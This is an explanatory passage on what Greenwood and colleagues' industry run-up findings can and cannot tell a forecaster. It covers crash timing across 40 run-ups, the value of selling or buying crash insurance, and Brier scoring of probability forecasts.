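Computer software shares met Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a run-up in March 1999. A forecaster who knew their results could have given a 53% chance of a 40% fall beginning within two years. The shares rose another 59% over the next 11 months, then lost 60%. The two-year forecast would have counted as a hit, but a forecast of a crash by September 1999, based on the same reasoning, would have been a false alarm.

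The months to the peak in all 21 crashes show how little the rule can say about dates.

| Peak after the run-up was first flagged | Run-ups | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 months | 9 | 23% |
| 4 to 6 months | 2 | 5% |
| 7 to 9 months | 4 | 10% |
| 10 to 12 months | 4 | 10% |
| 13 to 17 months | 2 | 5% |
| No crash within two years | 19 | 48% |

Even with the best three-month window, a forecast would have been wrong more than three times in four. A forecaster has to choose between a two-year window, with about even odds of being right, and a narrow one that will probably be wrong.

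The wide window would not have helped much with an ordinary decision to sell. Industries returned about 10 percentage points less than Treasury bills over the two years after a run-up, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. An investor who sold after all 40 run-ups would have missed an average gain of 46% in the 19 that did not end in a crash.

Knowing that a crash is more likely after a run-up helps with controlling risk. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays $100 if an industry falls 40% within two years is worth $14 at the base rate and about $53 after a run-up. Anyone who could buy it for $30 after a run-up would profit on average, though they would lose the $30 almost half the time. Real sellers of such insurance charge more when an industry is volatile, which removes part of the advantage. A bank that lends against shares can also use the higher probability by lending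 less, and a retiree who could not recover from a 40% loss can use it by holding fewer shares.

A forecaster who gives probabilities also builds a record that others can score. If 21 of 40 run-ups crash, someone who says 53% each time has a Brier score of about 0.25 on those cases, while someone who says 14% each time scores about 0.40. This advantage is much larger than the one in the earlier example of a forecaster with modest skill, but it partly reflects hindsight, because the 53% comes from the same 40 run-ups. US industries have produced roughly one run-up every two years, often several at once, so a live test of the 53% would take decades.
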